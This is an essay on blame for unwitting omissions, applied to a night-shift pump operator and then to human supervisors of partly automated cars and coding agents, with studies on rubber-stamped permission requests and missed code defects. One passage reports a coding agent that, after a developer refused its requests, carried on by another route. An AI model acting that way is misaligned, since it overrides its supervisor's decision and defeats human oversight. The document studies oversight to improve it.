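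The main objection is that forgetting is often poor evidence of what someone cares about. Clarke describes Carol, who leaves a hot plate on when she goes to work and burns down the apartment, destroying her roommates' belongings. She is considerate and not generally forgetful, and nothing unusual happened that morning. Her roommates blame her, but it is hard to find any indifference in what she did. Matthew Talbert, who defends a quality-of-will view, accepts that ordinary forgetting usually reveals little about a person's values. He adds that people tend to see ill will where there is none, especially after a bad result. If he is right, Carol and Randy are both excused on a quality-of-will view, and its defenders largely agree with the sceptics about everyday lapses.

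Clarke suggests that Carol's roommates may be right to be angry, even if they would be wrong to resent her. She had good will towards them, but on this occasion she failed to act on it when she could have. This argument assumes that she could have remembered the hot plate.

### The capacity to notice and remember

*Capacity* views are meant to justify that assumption. Clarke's main example is Ann, who drives through a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. She is sober, within the speed limit and watching the road, but she has never driven this route before and has just realised how to solve a problem at work. Clarke thinks Ann is directly to blame, whether or not she did anything wrong earlier, because she is capable of noticing stop signs and able to keep more of her attention on her driving. Nothing unusual prevents her from doing either, so it is reasonable to expect her to see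 the sign.

Keeping one's attention on something is an action, and a tiring one. Noticing and remembering are not actions in this sense, but Clarke argues that they are still powers people have and sometimes fail to use. Something must explain why Ann missed the sign, but the explanation may not excuse her. She would be excused if a stroke had taken away her capacity to notice the sign, or if an overgrown shrub had hidden it. She would also be excused if a meteorite had exploded in front of her car, because although she might have kept the capacity, it would have been unreasonable to expect her to use it just then.

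Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who gave capacity views their name, also holds that people are to blame for an unwitting failure if they could and should have been aware of the relevant fact. "Could" here includes having a fair opportunity to use the capacity for awareness. Rudy-Hiller thinks people must also be to blame for their ignorance, while Clarke thinks it is enough that the ignorance falls below a reasonable standard. Both think the best evidence that someone has the capacity is that they have noticed or remembered such things on similar occasions.

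Levy objects that we can reasonably demand of people only what they can do for reasons they are aware of. While Ann was absorbed in a work problem, she saw no reason to pay more attention to the road. Levy thinks that if she had done so anyway, it would have been by chance or through a glitch. Clarke replies that Ann could have come to see the reason and then acted on it rationally. Levy can ask whether it was up to Ann that the reason did not occur to her.

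This disagreement is about whether a power that people cannot use at will can make them responsible. In favour of Clarke's view, it is hard to see how anyone could be a competent driver or nurse without such powers, and other people rely on these powers all the time. But Levy's objection has some force when people have no warning that their powers are about to fail. For this reason, Rudy-Hiller revised his own view in 2019 to also require that people be aware of the risk of a lapse and know how to avoid it.

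The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the revision with Frank, who is cooking when his partner tells him that guests who cannot eat gluten are coming. Frank has never had to change his plans like this before. He adapts the meal, entertains the guests and forgets the stove, which starts a fire. On the revised view, he is not to blame, because people may rely on their memories until they have some reason to make a special effort. A drawback of this revision is that it excuses many lapses for which people ordinarily blame each other.

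### Vigilance and reasonable demands

Murray and Vargas accept that people are to blame only for what they control, but they deny that Randy lacked control. He had what they call *vigilance*, the capacity to become consciously aware of moral or practical considerations that bear on what one is doing. People cannot attend to everything, so they rely heavily on habit. A slower control system interrupts a habit when something else matters more. It also stores plans for later and links them to cues. Randy walks to work by habit, and the sight of the liquor store should have reminded him of his errand. Murray and Vargas regard this system as part of Randy's control over himself, so they see no need to ask whether he also controls the system.

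Even with the capacity, Randy is blameworthy only if he fails to meet a reasonable demand to use it. Murray and Vargas compare him with Faye, who is poor and needs money for her family. Like Sam in Zimmerman's example, she walks past a shop without knowing that she would win a prize by going in. Unlike Faye, Randy had the information he needed but forgot it, though he could have written a note or set a reminder on his phone. His friendship with Al and his offer to buy the bourbon made it reasonable to demand that he remember.

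The demand varies with the setting. Murray's *Responsibility and Vigilance* gives the example of driving, which takes little effort on a straight, empty highway in Wyoming and much more on a narrow, crowded city street at night. Murray and Vargas describe two kinds of situation in which a demand is unreasonable. A person may have good grounds for refusing the role, as a hopeless navigator does when friends expect a guided tour of a foreign city. Or the circumstances may systematically defeat the person's competence, as when a good navigator believes the group is in Brussels but it is in Amsterdam.

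This account brings vigilance under the can-and-ought condition. Where r is something that would have prompted A to act, and A did not notice it:

> A is to blame for an omission that results from not noticing r only if A could have noticed r and ought to have noticed it.

Murray and Vargas's account is less successful in explaining why people deserve blame for a single lapse. They argue that people accept blame because they want others to regard them as reliable. When Randy admits that he forgot an errand, he shows that he can normally remember them. But they also say that one mistake does not threaten a solid reputation, just as one bad pass does not make anyone doubt LeBron James. If Randy has never forgotten anything before, he has little need to show that he is reliable, yet Al may still blame him. Murray and Vargas present their account as mainly descriptive and leave it to other theories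 to say what justifies blame.

They also admit that luck plays a part, since Randy did not choose whether seeing the shop would jog his memory. They think people have to tolerate some luck of this kind to get the benefits of self-control. That seems right in ordinary conditions, where the capacity usually works, but it is less convincing when the conditions make failure likely.

### Aquinas on the causes of omissions

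None of this helps when the person has already lost the capacity to act. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe a man, Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reactions are too slow. He could not have avoided the pedestrian at that moment, but he could have avoided getting drunk. The paper traces his responsibility for the accident to that earlier choice.

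Aquinas gives a version of tracing in the *Summa* article *Whether every sin includes an action?* (I-II, q. 71, a. 5). He again allows that an omission need not involve any act, but adds that something must have caused the person to omit what he could have done. Whether the omission is sinful depends on whether that cause was in his power.

Aquinas distinguishes several causes of missing church:

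- Sickness is not in the person's power, so the omission is not a sin.
- The person may decide not to go because it is too much trouble. In this case, the act of will is aimed at the omission itself.
- The person may choose to play at the time of the service. The choice is aimed at playing, and the omission is a side effect.
- The person may choose to sit up late the night before and so fail to go in the morning. Here too the omission is a side effect, but its cause comes earlier.

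In the last three cases, the omission is sinful. Sitting up late may be innocent in itself, and it causes a sin only because the person has to be somewhere the next morning. Aquinas does not require the person to have known what would follow. He says that if it does not occur to someone that what he wants to do will keep him from his duty, he might be guilty of negligence. The sceptics would excuse this person unless the oversight resulted from a fault he committed knowingly.

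### Planted Sharks and the can clause

Staying up late makes someone less able to do a duty, but people can also deliberately make a duty impossible to do. In *Planted Sharks*, a case Clarke takes from Sartorio, a person cannot save a drowning child because they released sharks the day before to prevent any rescue, so their inability is a poor excuse.

To write Clarke's exception for this case into his condition, let C stand for the claim that if A had intended to φ, A would have been able to:

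$$\text{Resp}(A,\neg\varphi) \rightarrow C \vee \text{Resp}(A,\neg C)$$

A person is responsible for not φ-ing only if C is true or the person is responsible for C being false. The can clause needs the same exception, so that an inability excuses people only if they are not responsible for it. Otherwise, a helmsman could escape blame for a wreck by throwing the wheel overboard.

Since "responsible" appears on both sides of the arrow, we cannot use the formula alone to determine when someone is responsible for an inability. The natural answer is to apply the can-and-ought condition again at the earlier time. The person who released the sharks could have left them where they were, and should have. But someone who fell ill, or whose boat sank and let the sharks loose through no fault of the crew, could not have prevented the inability. The sceptics' argument has to end in a knowing fault, but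 this way of looking back can end in an earlier failure, knowing or not, that the person could and should have avoided.

The exception does not cover Two Buttons, where Anna could not have prevented the explosion because Ben did not press his button. As Whittle points out about a similar exception in Clarke's 2014 book, neither worker is responsible for what the other does.

### How much must a person foresee?

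Dan's case is easy because everyone knows that alcohol makes driving dangerous. Vargas argues that in many other cases, people are to blame for a later harm they could not have foreseen when they still had control. If so, we have to give up tracing, drop the requirement of foresight, or admit that people are to blame less often than we think.

His best-known example is Jeff, a manager who dismisses a group of long-serving employees very rudely. At fifteen, Jeff noticed that rude boys seemed to do well with girls and set out to become like them. His rudeness is now automatic, so he supposedly lacks control over it. But no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen these dismissals.

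Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since people can usually resist even ingrained habits. If he does lack it, they say, his responsibility depends on how we describe what he had to foresee. He could have foreseen that if he made himself rude, he would treat some people badly, even though he could not have foreseen dismissing these employees on that day, or perhaps dismissing anybody. Similarly, Dan did not need to know which pedestrian he would hit to be responsible for hitting them.

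Another of Vargas's cases is about an omission. Paulina is in a Florida park with her two-year-old son when she sees an alligator near him. She freezes, partly from surprise and partly from an old fear of large reptiles, and the alligator takes the child. She could have had therapy for the fear years earlier, but she had no reason then to think it would ever put a child at risk. Fischer and Tognazzini think that if she really could not move, she is not responsible. They add that anyone who disagrees can trace her responsibility to her failure to find out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. The first answer is more convincing, because most parents don't research the animals at every place they visit, and it would be harsh to call them all negligent.

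Describing the foreseeable harm broadly can make it too easy to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Almost anyone can foresee that something bad might happen some day, and that can't be enough to make them responsible. A reasonable test is whether what the person could foresee gave them a reason to act differently at the time. The young Jeff had a reason not to become rude, which was the prospect of hurting people, but Paulina's fear gave her no comparable reason to have therapy before she had a child or any plans to visit Florida.

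Daniel Miller raises a different problem for anyone who requires only that the harm was *foreseeable*. Someone might blamelessly fail to foresee a foreseeable harm. Many philosophers who rely on tracing also believe that blameless ignorance excuses, so they would have to say that this person both is and is not to blame for the harm. They could reply that failing to foresee a reasonably foreseeable harm is always blameworthy. Clarke can avoid the problem more simply, since he doesn't accept that blameless ignorance always excuses.

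Even if we solve these problems, tracing back to a decision does not seem to help with Randy, because he never decided to risk forgetting the bourbon. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless (2017) propose a kind of tracing that needs no decision. They hold that people are responsible for an unwitting omission if they had an earlier opportunity to avoid it and were aware, in a general way, of the risk. They apply this to cases such as leaving a dog trapped in a hot car. Randy could have set a reminder when Al called, and like most adults he presumably knew that errands can slip his mind. On their account, he is therefore responsible even if he never thought of setting one.

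This answer to the puzzle is attractive because it requires more awareness than Clarke does, which partly meets Levy's objection, but not the knowing wrongdoing that makes blame so rare on the sceptics' view. It may excuse someone who forgets a stove for the first time, but this will be uncommon, since nearly everyone knows that people sometimes forget stoves. Murray objects to tracing in general because we blame people without first looking for an earlier moment when they went wrong. We do blame Al this way, but that does not show that blame is justified without such a moment.

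### A missed alarm on the night shift

Suppose that Ewa works alone at night, supervising the software that runs the pumps at a chemical plant. At three in the morning, the software fails to close a valve, and a silent red warning appears on her screen. She has five minutes to close the valve by hand, which would work. She does not notice the warning, and the leak injures a cleaner. Consider three explanations:

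- (a) She was watching a film on her phone. The company forbids this, and she knows why.
- (b) She had slept badly and was too tired to take in what was on the screen.
- (c) She was rested and sitting in front of the screen, but there had been no warnings for six months, and her mind had wandered.

In each version, closing the valve was Ewa's job, and she could have done it if she had intended to. The theories therefore disagree only about her failure to notice the warning. None of their defenders discusses Ewa, so the verdicts below come from applying the theories' conditions to her case.

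| Is Ewa to blame for the injury? | (a) Film | (b) Bad sleep | (c) Six quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing fault (Rosen, Zimmerman, Levy) | Yes, if she knew that watching was wrong and might make her miss a warning | Only if she knowingly did wrong by staying up or by working while tired | No |
| Quality of will (Smith, Talbert) | Yes, if watching showed indifference to other people's safety | Only if staying up or working while tired did | No, unless she missed the warning because she did not care |
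| Capacity (Clarke) | Yes | Yes, if she could still have noticed the warning and her tiredness was not extreme | Yes, if it was still reasonable to expect her to notice |
| Capacity with awareness of risk (Rudy-Hiller in 2019) | Yes | Yes, if she knew the risk and how to avoid it | No, unless she knew the risk and how to avoid it |
| Vigilance (Murray and Vargas) | Yes | Yes, unless the demand to stay alert was unreasonable | No, if long quiet periods defeat competent people's attention |
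| Voluntary cause (Aquinas) | Yes | Yes if she chose to stay up, no if she was ill | No, unless she could have kept her mind on the screen |
| Foreseeable result of an earlier choice (Fischer and Tognazzini) | Yes | Yes, if the tiredness resulted from a choice whose risk she could have foreseen | No, unless she neglected a precaution whose importance she could have foreseen |
| Past opportunity (Nelkin and Rickless) | Yes | Yes, if she knew the risk in general and could have rested or asked for relief | Only if she knew the risk in general and had a chance to guard against it |

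Watching the film is close to Aquinas's example of someone who plays at the time of the service. It is the easiest case, though even here the sceptics would hold Ewa responsible only if she knew she was doing wrong. If she sincerely believed that she could watch the film and still look up often enough, they would excuse her for the injury. Most of the other theories would still hold her responsible, because her belief was careless and the company's rule should have made her question it.

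Whether Ewa is at fault for sleeping badly before a night shift depends on the cause. If she stayed up all day playing games, she resembles Aquinas's churchgoer who sits up late. If roadworks outside her bedroom kept her awake, the cause of her tiredness was outside her power, as sickness would be. She may still have had a choice when she arrived at work. If she could tell that she was tired, and could have asked a colleague to take over without losing pay, then working the shift anyway was a failure she could have avoided. Nelkin and Rickless's view applies to this opportunity even if she never thought of asking. If the company punishes people who ask for relief, the opportunity was hardly fair.

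The theories differ most over the six quiet months. On a simple capacity view, Ewa seems to be to blame, because she was rested and had noticed warnings before. But none of those warnings had come after six months without one, so her record on earlier shifts is weak evidence of what she could do on this one. Experiments on attention could test whether long quiet periods cause even competent people to miss warnings. If such periods do, her situation systematically defeats competence in Murray and Vargas's sense. The demand that she notice the warning was then unreasonable, and the can-and-ought condition does not support blaming her.

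Training could change this verdict. Suppose the company had taught Ewa about the effects of long quiet periods and told her to write down the valve readings every fifteen minutes, which would have shown her the warning in time. If she had neglected to write them down, her case would be much closer to the film case. Merely telling her that attention fades would not have the same effect, because she would know the risk but not how to prevent it.

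The company was also better placed than Ewa to discover the problem. It could have sent test warnings during quiet months and counted how many its operators missed. If it never did, we can ask, as Aquinas did of anyone who is ignorant, whether it could and should have known.

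## Whether people who supervise automated systems can intervene in time

If Ewa had noticed the red warning, she would still have had to work out what it meant and close the valve within five minutes. An operator can prevent a harm only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. Researchers have measured how often people complete these steps and at which step they fail.

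### Five steps

We can divide an intervention into five steps. The operator must notice that something is wrong, understand what would put it right, decide to do that, and act. The action must then succeed, which means that the system responds and the harm does not happen. If T is the time from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when the harm is avoidable, and each t is the time one step takes, the operator has enough time only if:

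$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{succeed}} \le T$$

Preventing the harm requires all of these steps, so the can clause excuses someone who is unable to take one of them, unless the inability is their own fault. Kemal could have taken the first four steps, but his disconnected button made the fifth impossible. The clause does not excuse an operator who could take a step but doesn't bother to.

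A similar list appears in research on human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions. *Causal power* is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what would reduce the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. The first three correspond to the five steps:

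| Step | Example of an operator who cannot take it | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander | Self-control, and so epistemic access |
| Understand | The screen shows a command but not what it will do | Epistemic access |
| Decide | The operator is having a seizure | Self-control |
| Act | The override is available only for a split second | Causal power |
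| Succeed | The stop button does not work | Causal power |

The table omits fitting intentions because an operator who doesn't want to prevent a harm may still be able to. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility, so an indifferent operator who meets them is ineffective but responsible. Their definition of responsibility doesn't require that the person ought to have prevented the harm, but this matters little for operators, who have that duty as part of their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of oversight jobs and interfaces, adopts the same four conditions and adds advice on making the work motivating.

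### Attention on long watches

Psychologists have studied the first step since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews their research. Mackworth found in 1948 that people watching or listening for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, so an employer who only tells operators to stay alert has probably done little to help them.

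The reason detection declines is less clear. People might become worse at telling signals from the background, or they might become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. In early experiments, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss in the ability to distinguish signals. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers now attribute much of the decline to motivation and effort. If they are right, many people who miss signals late in a watch could still have detected them. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop attending to the display because they look away or daydream. This is the most likely explanation in Ewa's case, since a red warning is hard to mistake once someone looks at it.

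Waiting also slows people's reactions. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to judge whether each significant change of speed, altitude, heading or flaps followed a rule. Each change lasted three seconds, with waits of 8 to 92 seconds between changes. Participants reacted more slowly after longer waits, and they did not respond in about 10 per cent of trials.

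Neither set of experiments reproduces Ewa's night shift. Her quiet period was far longer than a laboratory could arrange, but her warning stayed on the screen for five minutes rather than three seconds. The evidence makes it likely that her attention would lapse at times, but it does not show that a competent operator would have looked away for all five minutes.

Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* that distraction was a factor in 28.7 per cent of crashes where the driver was using driver assistance, compared with 9.8 per cent of other crashes. Journalists may be more likely to report crashes involving distracted drivers, though, and the figures do not separate drivers who chose to look at a phone from those whose minds wandered.

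### A car that drifts into the oncoming lane

Drivers of partly automated cars have much less time than Ewa. The car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch it and take over if it goes wrong. When such a car crashes, investigators usually use reaction times from ordinary driving to work out whether the driver could have avoided the collision. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this is fair.

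The researchers first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a country road and found that both could cross the centre line in tight curves. Regulations limit the sideways acceleration that the automation may produce to 3 metres per second squared. In a curve with a radius of 190 metres, the car can therefore stay on course only up to this speed:

$$v = \sqrt{3 \times 190} \approx 23.9 \text{ m/s} \approx 86 \text{ km/h}$$

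They then reproduced the problem in a simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. The 32 participants were 24 to 46 years old. The 16 who had experience with driver assistance also read an information sheet about the system's limits and how to override it. All participants could keep their hands where they liked, but the car prompted them to touch the wheel if they let go for 15 seconds.

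In the first scenario, the car drove perfectly for 8.7 kilometres and then ran wide in a curve. When it crossed the centre line, an oncoming car was about 140 metres away, and the two would collide in 2.75 seconds. A warning to take over appeared 0.35 seconds later. In the road tests, too, the warning had come only after the car crossed the line.

One participant, who had little confidence in such systems, was steering by hand. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane. None of them ignored the danger, since 30 steered back and one steered and braked. But 29 had their hands on or between their knees when the car reached the line. Seeing where the car was going made them realise they had to take over, so the warning came too late to help.

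Paula and colleagues divided the reaction into three parts. At 100 km/h, the limit on German country roads, a car travels 27.8 metres per second, which gives the following distances:

| Part of the reaction | Time in seconds | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the situation | 0.25–0.49 | 7–14 m |
| Moving the hands to the wheel and starting to steer | 0.34–0.54 | 9–15 m |
| Turning the wheel far enough | 0.59–0.71 | 16–20 m |
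| Total | 1.18–1.74 | 33–48 m |

The total covers the whole steering reaction, including the usual delay. Investigators expect a surprised driver who is already steering by hand to react in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 17 to 33 metres. The rest of the total is the time it takes to get the hands back to the wheel.

Whether these drivers "could have acted" depends on which outcome is meant. Once the car began to cross the line, they could not have kept it in its lane. But on average they were back in their lane after 1.91 seconds, soon enough to avoid the oncoming car. If that car had been only 1.5 seconds away, the same reaction would usually have been too slow to avoid it. The can clause would then excuse them for the crash as well as for leaving the lane.

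The participants who left the lane could have avoided it by steering through the curve themselves, as the cautious participant did. But nothing in the previous 8.7 kilometres suggested that they needed to, and the 16 who had read about the system's limits did no better. It would therefore be hard to trace their responsibility to a failure to take the wheel earlier.

The second scenario tested the drivers' decisions more than how quickly they reacted. The car braked hard for no reason with a truck following, and the only way to override the braking was to press the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers did so before the car stopped. Seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did not move their foot. Only two of the seven who succeeded had read the information sheet, which explained what to do.

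Paula and colleagues write that the other 25 "could not" override the braking, but the experiment shows only that they did not. Each had a working pedal and was physically able to press it. But accelerating when a car brakes in an emergency goes against what drivers have practised, so the 25 may have an excuse even if they still had the capacity to respond correctly, like Clarke's driver startled by an exploding meteorite.

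Some older studies found similar delays. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed cars out of their lane. Drivers took an average of 1.27 seconds to start steering when the automation was on and 0.69 seconds when driving manually. But in another study they cite, drivers who had experience with the automation and knew its limits braked about as quickly as in manual driving.

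### Checking work that looks right

Supervisors of AI systems that write code or search the web usually have minutes rather than seconds to intervene, but they may not notice faulty work because it can look finished. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for further information. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely when a system is reliable, because people can then reasonably direct their attention elsewhere.

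In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 participants through each step of checking. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that an automatic check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that this check covered only basic functions.

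In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

| Stage reached in tasks with a silent defect | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Usable tasks | 71 |
| Participant checked beyond the automatic check | 65 |
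| Participant produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 out of 71. Most failures came at the second step, where people noticed that they should check the code and did so, but their checks could not have exposed the fault. Some asked the agent that had written the code to check it. Participants rarely realised that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the failed tasks for which they gave a rating.

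Better displays do not necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. With a standard record of the agent's steps, they judged 73 per cent of the answers correctly and took 233 seconds on average. A new display that listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements it had met raised accuracy only to 77 per cent. With the new display, people correctly rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The study was small, so these differences are uncertain.

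Participants in both studies had the means to find most of the errors. They could run code or open the original websites, and nobody stopped them from taking longer. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The can clause therefore seems to give them less of an excuse than it gives the drivers. Whether it excuses them at all depends on whether they could have thought of the right test, which is the same kind of question as whether Randy could have remembered the bourbon.

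### Approving an agent's actions

Besides writing code, coding agents run commands, open files and use the internet, often taking many steps to complete one task. By default, many have stopped before risky steps to ask for permission. This seems to give the supervisor ideal conditions for intervening, because the agent waits for an answer and refusing takes one key press.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that people are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session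 and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

These figures come from a company that was explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the figure was 61 per cent. Of the developers who knew of security problems with agents, 70 per cent reported approving actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not.

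The number of requests is part of the explanation. Anthropic says that developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and another Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, or four hours a day over five working days. In that time, a developer who did nothing else could spend 288 seconds on each of 50 requests, or 72 seconds on each of 200.

Many commands take less time than that to read, but some are hard to judge even with more time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an April 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the reports, an uninformative request like this contributed to the damage. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of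 requests.

A developer who receives 200 approval requests is in a similar position to Lena on her ten-hour watch. If a proper check takes two minutes, the developer can check any one request, but checking all of them would take almost seven hours. The can clause does not excuse approving a command that a few seconds' reading would have shown to be dangerous. It more plausibly excuses not examining every script.

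When an agent does not wait for permission, the supervisor has to keep up with it. If n agents each take r actions a minute, the time available per action is:

$$\text{seconds per action} = \frac{60}{n \times r}$$

If each agent takes six actions a minute, a supervisor has 10 seconds per action with one agent and 3.3 seconds with three. The supervisor can hardly read every action at that speed and has to look for signs of trouble instead. Experienced users seem to work this way. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's data, the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises from 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

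Refusing an agent's requests does not always stop it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If a refusal only makes an agent find another way to do the same thing, then refusing is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and the supervisor is no better off than Kemal.

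Many agents do less between human interventions than these examples suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person reviewing ten steps has a much better chance of intervening in time than one who returns to several hundred.

### What makes intervention more likely

Some of these failures are avoidable. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and slow reactions. Feedback may help with more complicated work too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done on the first three tasks, participants fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

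Seeing a system fail also makes people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an occasional failure will not keep an operator alert through a long run of successes.

Training works best when people practise the response. The information sheet about phantom braking did not help drivers who had never tried overriding the braking. Sterz and colleagues recommend showing trainees actual system errors, which they say can help people spot such errors better later.

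Attention monitoring has had mixed results. Paula and colleagues attribute their drivers' attentiveness to repeated requests to touch the wheel, but attentive drivers still left the lane. In the autopilot experiment, Ficarella and colleagues could predict slow reactions from eye movements better than chance, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that gaze did not reliably reveal whether someone was checking code effectively. A monitor that detects mind-wandering would help Ewa more than it would help someone who is looking at faulty code.

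Earlier warnings would give drivers more time. Paula and colleagues recommend warning drivers before the curve, and at least 1.74 seconds before they need to have taken over. A car at 100 km/h travels about 48 metres in that time. They did not test this recommendation, and a driver might spend some of the extra time trying to work out what the warning was about.

For coding agents, the best results come from asking people to judge fewer, more meaningful things. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may need correction more often, but the difference at least shows that the same users do not approve everything. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work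 later. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, most often because it had misunderstood the task.

Automation can take over part of the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and since August 2026 it has reviewed actions by default for most individual users. This removes many of the routine requests that wear people down, but a supervisor may never see a dangerous action that the check allows, and so may have no chance to refuse it.

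### One operator and the average

All these figures describe groups, whereas the can clause concerns one person on one occasion. The 13.6 per cent of testers who refused a dangerous command might read every request, while the rest read none. Or every tester might have had about a one-in-seven chance of reading that request. The same ambiguity arose with Tomas's brake, which might have been reliable on some cranes or unreliable on all of them.

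The programming study suggests that performance varies between people and between tasks. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent. But 16 of the 36 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, so their misses were not simply due to a lack of skill. This does not prove that they could have caught both, because some defects were much harder. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. As with Ewa's record on earlier shifts, past successes are good evidence only if the tasks were similar.

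A result is more informative when everyone fails. Under a common rule of thumb, if nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. For the 31 drivers, that limit is about 10 per cent, so a driver in the same situation who says leaving the lane was unavoidable is very likely to be right. This estimate applies only to similar drivers on a similar curve, and Paula and colleagues deliberately left out older people, who tend to react more slowly.

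Judging a driver by a standard reaction time can also be unfair to that individual. The ranges that Paula and colleagues report are confidence intervals for averages, so some drivers fall outside them. Drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to process the situation, with a standard deviation of 0.26 seconds, so some took far longer than others.

Averages are more useful for deciding what we may reasonably demand of anyone in the job, which falls under the ought clause. Suppose most competent operators could have stopped a machine in two seconds, but Farid needed three and had only two. He could not have stopped it in time, so the can clause excuses him for that failure. But if he took the job knowing he was too slow for it, he may be at fault for taking it. If most operators would have needed three seconds and Nadia needed only one, she has no such excuse once she has seen the danger. But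 her quick reactions do not oblige her to notice things that competent people usually miss.

Judging Farid or Nadia therefore requires evidence about that person and that occasion, such as when the warning appeared, where the operator's hands were, and how the operator had responded to similar earlier warnings. For cars, some of this evidence is becoming easier to get, because international rules in force since 2022 provide for new vehicles to record what their driver assistance was doing in the last five seconds before a crash. Records of coding agents are less complete. Only 20 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a record of what the agent did and what the supervisor saw, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the supervisor could have stopped it.

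## What the law requires of human supervisors

Courts judge one person on one occasion, but legislators have to decide in advance when a supervisor must intervene, without knowing what that supervisor will be able to do. Most of the rules they have written so far concern cars. Some require the person in the driver's seat to watch the road constantly, and others let that person look away until the car signals them to take over.

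### How much of the driving the car does

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, divides driving automation into six levels. The research service of the German parliament describes them in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026):

| Level | What the car does | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drive |
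| 1 | Helps with either steering or speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed together | Watch the road and the system constantly, and step in at any time |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain situations | Take over when the car asks, usually within a few seconds |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain situations and can always bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing while the system is driving |
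| 5 | Drives itself wherever a competent human could | Nothing |

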